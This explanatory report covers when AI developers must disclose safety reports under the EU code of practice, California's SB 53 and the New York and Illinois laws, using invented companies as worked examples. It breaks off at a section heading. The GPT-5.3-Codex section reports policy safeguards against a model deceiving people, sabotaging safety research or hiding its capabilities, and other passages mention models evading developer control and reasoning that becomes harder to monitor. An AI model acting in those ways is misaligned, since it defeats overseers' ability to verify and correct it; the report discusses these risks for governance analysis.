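# Safety reports after release: when AI developers must disclose risks, and what regulators can verify as software changes

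## What is disclosed, to whom, and when

Developers of advanced AI models write safety reports, which describe a model, the severe harms it could cause or help someone cause, and the developer's measures against those harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish them. Developers began doing this voluntarily, and since 2025 the European Union and California have written parts of the practice into law.

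Much of the argument about these reports concerns timing. EU law requires many ordinary products to be checked against legal requirements before they are first sold. But an AI model may be released on the same day as its safety report, or before it, and the developer can keep changing the model afterwards under the same name.

### The models and the documents

Google DeepMind calls its most powerful foundation models "frontier models". A foundation model learns from a broad body of data and can take on many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers wanted a measurable threshold, so they count the operations used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that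 a model above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure. A model between the two thresholds can therefore fall under the European reporting duties but not the Californian ones.

Several documents with different subjects and readers are called "safety reports". One is the safety framework, a company's standing policy, which sets levels of risk and the safeguards the company would need at each level. A framework covers all of a company's models and changes on its own schedule. Google DeepMind, for example, has issued four versions since May 2024, the latest in April 2026.

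A model report applies the framework to a particular model. The fullest specification of one is in Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary EU code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the code's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer describes how it built the model, what the model can do and which versions are on sale. It explains in detail why it judges the risks acceptable, and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It supplies its test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describes the safeguards and their limitations. It also outlines how it plans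 to develop the model over the following six months.

A system card, or model card, is the public counterpart, and developers usually publish it at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to a model's honesty about its own work. Under the EU code, though, the public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

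California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Large developers must also send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

### How a model reaches its users

A developer's own staff are normally the first to use a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use before most employees could run Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI judged the model capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, and its policy required safeguards even inside the company. These safeguards included encryption of the stored model and monitoring that alerts people who can halt the work.

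A limited preview often follows. Axios reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days" (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in limited preview, offering it only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

With general access, people usually use the model through an app or through software that sends requests to a programming interface (an API). The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. The EU code lists initially withholding the weights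 as one possible safety measure, and the duty to guard a model against theft lapses once its weights are public.

The law has to define one of these moments as the release. In the EU it is placing on the market, which the Act defines as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market, according to Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Commission reads this broadly, to include offering a model through an API, a download or a cloud service, as well as internal use that is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. California's term is "deploy", which covers letting any third party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software, but not giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can evaluate it. A preview for companies that use the model in their work probably counts as deployment, however few companies take part.

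### Three dates

"The safety report came after release" can refer to any of three dates. The assessment date is when the developer finishes its risk assessment and decides to go ahead. The filing date is when a regulator receives the report. The publication date is when anyone can read it. As an example, an invented company called Alder has customers in Europe and the United States and a new model called Alder 4.

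| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Alder finishes its risk assessment and decides to launch |
| 2 March | Alder opens the model to all customers, publishes a system card and sends the AI Office a short interim report |
| 16 March | The AI Office receives the full model report |

Alder filed its safety report two weeks after release. The EU code permits a gap of up to 15 business days on certain conditions. Alder had still assessed the model before launch, and the public had a system card before the regulator had the full report.

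Suppose also that Alder had given the model to twelve European firms on 9 February for use in their daily business. The assessment would also have been late if counted from that day. Whether Alder broke its commitments would then depend on whether the preview was the first making available. The definition sets no minimum number of customers.

The assessment, filing and publication dates matter for different reasons. An assessment can change the decision to launch only if it ends before launch. The filing date determines whether an authority has a chance to object before people use the model, and it has very little chance if a report of several hundred pages arrives on launch day. The publication date determines what customers and independent researchers can examine when they start to rely on the model. Late publication is only weak evidence that the developer skipped its tests, and a regulator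 may not have read a report that was published on time.

### Disclosure is not approval

Checking before sale means that a product may not go on the market until someone has established that it meets the legal requirements. EU product law calls this procedure conformity assessment, and either the maker or an outside body carries it out. Checking after sale consists of post-market monitoring by the maker and market surveillance by a public authority. The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *article 3*, defines post-market monitoring for AI systems as collecting and reviewing experience from their use to spot any need for corrective action. In market surveillance, the authority examines products already on sale and acts against those that break the rules.

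The developer must assess a model's risks before sale, and an authority receives the resulting model report, but the developer decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the launch, and even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Commission's powers apply mostly to models already in use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls, all from 2 August 2026, and the Commission can also impose fines. SB 53 does not require approval either, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state a reason to act if a report turns out to be untrue. A regulator that has received a report may not yet have formed a view on it.

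### What can change under the same name

The "model" that users interact with is a set of parts, most of which the developer can replace after launch without renaming it.

A developer can change a model's weights by training it further, then release the new version under the old name. In its card for Astra, OpenAI compares the model with earlier ones and cautions that the earlier models' scores may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at their launch.

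The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A developer can change it without training the model, yet the safety case can depend partly on it. Anthropic found that its new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of the problem by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app. Companies that build their own products on the same model write their own system prompts, which may not include the fix.

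Safety filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that monitor what goes into and comes out of the model. They can make a large difference even when the weights are identical, as they are in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without the cybersecurity filters, the model scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits. When the filters are on, such requests fall back to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. Filters can also change quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and by 11 June had altered the filter meant to stop people from using the model to build rival frontier models.

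Tools let a model search the web, run code and operate other software as well as answer questions. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. The launch edition of the card did not mention them.

The last item is the amount of computation used per answer. Current models reason at length before they reply, and a setting controls how long they do so. More computation generally improves answers, but it can also reveal dangerous abilities that do not appear at lower settings. This is presumably why the code lists an increase in such computation as a possible reason to revise a model report.

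Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that reduced the quality of its coding product. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every turn. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction limiting final responses to 100 words in most cases. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Users complained that the models had got worse, though customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. Anthropic's own use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and it had not undone all three changes until 20 April. The report does not suggest that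 the changes made the models dangerous. But Anthropic took weeks to work out what had changed despite having complete access to its own system, and an outside regulator would have far less access.

### One version at one time

A test result applies to one combination of weights, prompt, filters, tools and reasoning effort. If each of these had only two settings, there would be 32 combinations, and developers test a few. Unless it noted otherwise, Anthropic evaluated the final snapshots (saved copies of a model at one point in training) of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It decided case by case whether to include the extra safeguards. OpenAI ran some tests without the system-level safeguards that customers' versions have, to see how the model behaves without them. This is sensible to measure, but the results don't describe the product as sold.

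The EU code's glossary acknowledges that there may be "many different versions of the same model". For risk assessment, it generally treats "model" as covering all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. This makes the report broader, but it still describes only the versions that existed, or that the developer planned, when it was written.

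Developers revise their system cards, and a new changelog entry may record a change in the product or only in the document. Anthropic's 11 June entry covers a change in how a filter behaved. Its 25 June entry corrects the summary's description of one risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. OpenAI's September entries include new health scores for Astra, after the company found that it had set up the original test wrongly. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company says that system cards "describe safety metrics at launch" and that a separate web page carries later results.

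artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a provider's legal obligations run from the start of a model's main training through to modifications made after it is on the market. A developer that filed an accurate report on time for one version can therefore still owe the regulator an account of the version that replaced it.

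## The EU rule: assess before release, file by release, with a possible delay

Under the AI Act, a developer has contact with its European regulator well before launch. Article 52 obliges the developer of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission, whose published answers on the code of practice give the deadline as "without delay". A company can usually predict when a model will reach the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an earlier version of the code, had developers estimate the computation before a training run and notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The drafters responded to the worry that this created a new duty to estimate by saying that training runs cost so much that companies are unlikely to start one without a reasonable idea of how much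 computation it will need. A developer that notifies at this stage may not have tested anything yet.

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four duties under Article 55. The developer must evaluate the model to identify systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. None of these duties sets a deadline for giving the authority a safety report. That deadline comes from the code of practice, which, according to the Commission, helps developers meet existing duties without adding new ones.

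### The assessment has no extension

The code's third chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the timetable and applies only to models with systemic risk. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment at least before the developer places the model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks the model could create, such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. It then analyses each risk, using tests of the model among other evidence, and compares the results with the criteria in its safety framework. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the whole process, and should not place the model on the market until the process is complete.

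The developer does not have to repeat earlier work that still applies to the model. It does some of that work during training, by running lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of computation.

The chapter drafted by Samwald and colleagues requires a developer to confirm its framework within four weeks after the Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before launch. Confirming the framework means approving it under the company's own governance procedures. The developer must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. By launch day, the Office should therefore know what level of risk the company considers acceptable, though not yet how the model scored.

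### The report can be late

Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office access to the model report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. They may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report "without delay".

The measure describes no application process for the extra time and no test of good faith, so a developer may not learn that the Office doubts its good faith until the Office objects. The Commission's answers on the code also mention good faith, but for a different purpose. Until 2 August 2026, the Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and did not reproach them for violating the Act. That leniency has ended, and it is unclear how readily the Office will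 now presume good faith when a company wants three more weeks. "Without delay" is also vague, although an interim report that arrived a week after launch would be hard to reconcile with it.

Measure 7.7 is also in some tension with the commitment it implements, in which signatories promise to create the model report before placing the model on the market. Read strictly, the commitment requires the full report to exist at launch, so only its delivery can be delayed. But a developer with a finished report could simply send it, and the interim report would have little purpose. The extra days are probably meant for developers that have completed the tests and drafted the report but still need internal approvals. On either reading, the risk assessment cannot be delayed, since Measure 1.2 allows no extension.

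The interim report must contain the material described in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The rest may follow.

| Part of the model report | Main contents | Due, if the developer uses the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Why the risks are acceptable, and with what safety margin; when that reasoning would fail; how the company decided | Without delay |
| Changes in the risk landscape (7.5) | Technical developments that affect how well anyone can assess or reduce risks | Without delay |
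| Model description (7.1) | Design, training, versions, intended behaviour, system prompt | Within 15 business days |
| Risk analysis and safeguards (7.3) | Risk estimates, test results and samples, safeguards and their limitations, security | Within 15 business days |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for having used no evaluator | Within 15 business days |

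Most of a model report concerns one model, but the "risk landscape" covers what a developer discovers while building it that changes the risks from other models too. The chapter's examples include a much more efficient model design, better ways of spreading a training run over many sites, and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which weakens any safeguard that depends on reading it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A developer that noticed such a change in its own model would have to disclose it in the interim report rather than wait for the full one.

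### A release on 1 March 2027

Suppose an invented company, Birch, trains its first model above the European threshold and plans to release it on Monday 1 March 2027. It notifies the Commission early, on 5 October 2026, and later decides to use the full permitted delay.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Birch notifies the Commission under Article 52 |
| 2 November 2026 | Last day for Birch to confirm its safety framework |
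| 9 November 2026 | Last day for the framework to reach the AI Office, if Birch confirmed it on 2 November |
| Before 1 March 2027 | Birch completes the full risk assessment and judges the risks acceptable |
| 1 March 2027 | Birch releases the model and sends the interim report |
| 22 March 2027 | Last day for the full model report |

The fifteenth business day after the launch is Monday 22 March, so the delay lasts three calendar weeks. On launch day the AI Office has had Birch's general policy for almost four months, but it is only beginning to learn about the model.

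On 1 March the Office has Birch's argument but lacks most of the evidence. It can still compare Birch's reasoning with the framework to see whether the company applied its own criteria. It can also see how large a safety margin Birch left and whether independent evaluators influenced the decision to launch.

The conditions under which Birch's reasoning would fail are perhaps the most useful part, because people are now using the model. Suppose Birch's case depends on filters that block help with cyberattacks, and Birch says its reasoning would fail if someone found a reliable way past them. If users publish a working method on 5 March, the Office can recognise the problem without waiting for another document. It can also try the model itself, like any other customer.

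The Office would find it much harder to judge whether the argument was sound to begin with. Suppose Birch writes that the model gives a novice little help towards a biological weapon. To check this, the Office would want to know the scores and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. It would also want Birch's comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from a model pushed to its limits. All of this belongs to Measure 7.3 and may arrive on 22 March. The sample outputs may also arrive then, and they could show whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge, a refusal or a badly built test.

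Information about outside evaluations is split awkwardly between the two reports. The interim report must explain whether and how independent evaluators informed the decision, but the evaluators' reports can come three weeks later. Even then, the Office receives only those that are available and that the evaluators' confidentiality obligations allow Birch to share. The description of the model's versions and its system prompt can also come later. Without them, the Office cannot be sure that the model it tries in the first week is configured like the one Birch tested.

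The Office can ask for more in the meantime. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after launch, and the Office can request them. Measure 7.7 does not suspend this, and the Commission has wider powers of investigation under the Act. Still, writing a request and waiting for the answer would use up much of the three weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

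Staffing also limits the Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. In a statement accompanying the final chapter, its drafters supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies, which would give the 36-person unit roughly two to seven people per company. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

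A unit of this size would probably need more than three weeks to examine a full model report anyway, so the delay makes little difference in routine cases. It matters more when the Office already has a reason for concern and wants the test results at once. It also matters more when a developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer cannot undo the release, but Measure 7.7 makes no exception for this.

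### No approval follows

The code sets no period for the Office to reply to the full report, and the only approval of a report that the chapter mentions is the company's own. If the Office does nothing, Birch keeps selling the model.

Missing the filing deadline probably has indirect legal consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But those fines are for breaches of the Act, and the filing date is in a voluntary code. For signatories, the Commission has said it will focus on monitoring whether they follow the code. A company that files late without meeting the conditions would find it harder to cite the code as proof that it complies with Article 55, and would invite closer attention.

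In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Their criticism applies whether a report is on time or late, because the developer writes it either way.

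Measure 10.2 sets no date for the public summary, which must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. It also requires no summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model under the code's criteria. Birch may well publish a system card on 1 March, but the code does not require it to do so that day.

### How the deadline moved

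Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the process had more than 1,400 participants by the Commission's count. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Developers worried that having to submit a model report might mean they needed approval before deployment. The drafters answered in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the report was due "at the time of market placement, not before". Their reply suggests that the first draft had at least left room for an earlier deadline. They still encouraged developers to send the report two weeks before launch.

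The second draft had stricter rules for the model report than the final code. It required a developer to document its evidence fully in the report before deploying a model, even internally. It also proposed a target of publishing a redacted model report, or a summary such as a system card, within five days of release.

Developers had also objected to publication, calling it overly burdensome and saying it went beyond the Act. The drafters responded by letting them remove sensitive commercial information and use system cards as a substitute. The first draft had also required the model report to match what the company had used internally for its decision. Some respondents predicted that legal departments would then insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. This fear is reasonable, since a company that must hand over its internal analysis has a motive to commission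 less of it. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was the basis for the last round of comments, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The final code no longer included the encouragement to file early or the five-day target for publication, and it added the interim report and the 15 business days. Under the second draft, Birch would have been encouraged to file by 15 February 2027, but under the final code it can file on 22 March, five weeks later.

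The only reason Measure 7.7 gives for the delay is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and it does not name anyone who asked for the delay. Developers benefit most, and their objections to the first draft had favored a change of this kind. In return, the extra time depends on the AI Office's opinion of the company, so a developer that has misled the Office before may have to file in full on launch day.

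### Who signed, and what the others must do

These dates apply only to companies that have signed the safety and security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has also accepted the filing deadline. Many of the 21 may never have to file a model report, because the duty covers only the most advanced models.

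Euronews (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. The Commission adds names as it confirms them, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives a figure of more than 180 organisations, but this appears to refer to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. This criticism has some basis on the filing date, since Article 55 contains no such deadline. The Commission answers that the code is voluntary and describes one possible way to comply. xAI similarly complained of "overreach" in the chapters it left unsigned, according to TechInformed, which also noted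 that no Chinese developer was on the 2025 list. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the 21 either. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The accusation of force refers to the advantages of signing. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline also miss out on the legal certainty the code offers.

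Companies that don't sign the code must still meet every obligation in the Act. According to the European Commission, they must show by "other adequate means" that they comply, and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain why those measures are sufficient, for example in a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how these companies work. The Commission says it will typically need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model throughout its life.

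If Meta released a model with systemic risk on 1 March 2027, it would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks, as Birch did. But its safety report would have a deadline only if Meta proposed a date in its own account of how it complies or the Office requested the report, so neither 1 March nor 22 March would automatically be the deadline. Any developer that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring that model into line with the Act.

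## US state laws: publish at or before deployment

A developer that declines to sign the EU code has no fixed date for its safety report in Europe. California sets the date by statute, so companies cannot opt out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not provide for an interim report or extra time. It also has no waiting period, so a developer can publish the report and release the model to customers at the same time.

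### Who must publish

SB 53's basic duties apply to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started a training run intended to reach that figure. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only they must publish a safety framework and tell the public what their risk assessments found.

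According to the bill's findings, legislators wanted to impose less on smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is an imperfect way to identify them, because a new laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could train the world's most capable model and have to publish only the basic form of the report. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the definitions cover.

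The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Harm from a model that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

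### What the documents must contain

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy. The law does not prescribe any particular test, threshold or safeguard, but the state can penalise a company for breaking the rules it writes for itself.

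The framework must also explain how the company decides whether it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so developers largely decide for themselves which changes require a new report.

Every frontier developer's transparency report must give the company's website, a way for people to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of this would fit on one page, and none of it concerns danger. Large developers must add summaries of four things:

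- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

The number of results a company has to summarise in its report therefore depends on how many assessments it commits to in its framework.

Developers may make any redactions needed to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years.

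The deadline for the framework is looser than the one for the report, because a large developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and justify the change. Suppose that Birch, the invented company that plans a European release on 1 March 2027, has more than $500 million in revenue and a model that also exceeds California's threshold. If Birch drops a test from its framework on 26 February, it must publish the transparency report by 1 March but has until 28 March to publish the revised framework. On launch day, readers could therefore be comparing the report with the old framework.

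### False statements and penalties

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements about how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their framework. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a large developer that failed to follow its framework because of an honest misreading could still owe a penalty.

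Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, well below the EU's maximum fine. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller developer would face for publishing nothing.

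### A public page or a regulator's file

Birch must post its Californian report on its website by 1 March, but the AI Office may not receive the full European report until 22 March. The first test results the Office sees could well be those Birch published for California.

By 22 March, though, the Office would have the full report and know much more than any California official. SB 53 requires only summaries, and developers do not have to send the transparency report to any state agency. The attorney general initially sees only what developers publish online, as the public does, and would probably have to open an investigation to see the redacted passages.

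Because these documents are published, anyone can compare a system card with the framework and look for what is missing. Outsiders cannot do this with the EU's model report, which stays with the Office. But a developer has more reason to leave things out of a document it expects journalists and competitors to read.

Companies have some freedom to combine the documents they write for the two regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework. In it, OpenAI treats the EU model report and the California transparency report as different names for the same document. They can't be exactly the same, because the EU report goes to a regulator in confidence and the California report must be public. OpenAI presumably means that it bases both on the same assessment.

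### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted California's deadline. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common template for all three states' laws. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, calls the result "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

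| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Transparency report due | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
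| Risk summaries from large developers | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Company registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's amendment to the RAISE Act, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one very close to California's. The thresholds, deadline and required contents of the report are the same. New York's wording is slightly stricter for the framework, in which companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The law firm Wiley gives New York's dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

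New York's rules may later diverge further from California's. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services administers the state's law and can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The law mentions having companies send their frameworks to the office as one possibility, so New York could introduce a filing duty without passing another statute. SB 53 gives no Californian agency a comparable power over transparency reports.

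From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. SB 53 sets no such condition on entering the market. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so an official could confirm that it was complete without learning anything about the model.

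The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois law takes effect in two stages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the framework and the independent audits until 1 January 2028 but gives no separate starting date for the transparency report. The report therefore appears to be required from 2027, a year before the framework whose assessments it must summarise. This should matter little in practice, since large developers already need a framework for California.

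Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could use these files to compare many models automatically, or to detect when a company has changed a published result. But the law does not specify a format, and two companies' files could be hard to compare if the companies measured different things.

In all three states, enforcement of the report duty depends on the attorney general. Members of the public who find a gap in a report can complain, but these laws do not let them sue for the penalty. Because New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeated violations, three violations could cost a company up to $7 million in either state, compared with up to $3 million in California.

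### The federal position

Federal policy relies on cooperation. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

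The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to ask whether a model qualifies and to give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, give 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the design.

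This arrangement offers officials time with the model itself before any customer has it, which neither SB 53 nor the EU filing deadline guarantees. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can decline to take part. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Its threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not require anyone to publish them.

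The federal and Californian timetables can be compatible. Government testing would not normally count as deployment in California, but releasing the model to trusted partners probably would if they used it to defend their own networks. The public could then read a transparency report while the model was still unavailable to almost everyone.

The state laws may not last in their current form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Pillsbury, another law firm, reported in June 2026 on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The firm also noted that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

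### GPT-5.3-Codex: which safeguards had OpenAI promised?

Both public disputes over OpenAI's compliance with SB 53 began with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for classifying dangerous capabilities.

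Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that that policy called for special safeguards at the high level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking a commitment that SB 53 now made binding.

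OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Midas Project had misread the policy, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the safety report published with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

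The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The dispute is about what the policy required on the day of release. It did not require the missing safeguards if OpenAI's reading is right, but it did if the Midas Project's is. In that case, an explanation in the safety report cannot undo the breach, because the law requires a company to comply with its framework as well as describe it. OpenAI might argue that the explanation changed the framework, but it would then have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The uncertainty about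 autonomy weakens OpenAI's position on either reading, but it does not show that the company broke the law, because a framework can leave a decision to expert judgement and SB 53 does not require that judgement to be correct.

Nolan also asked the attorney general's office about the case. The office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

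### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: the missing risk tiers

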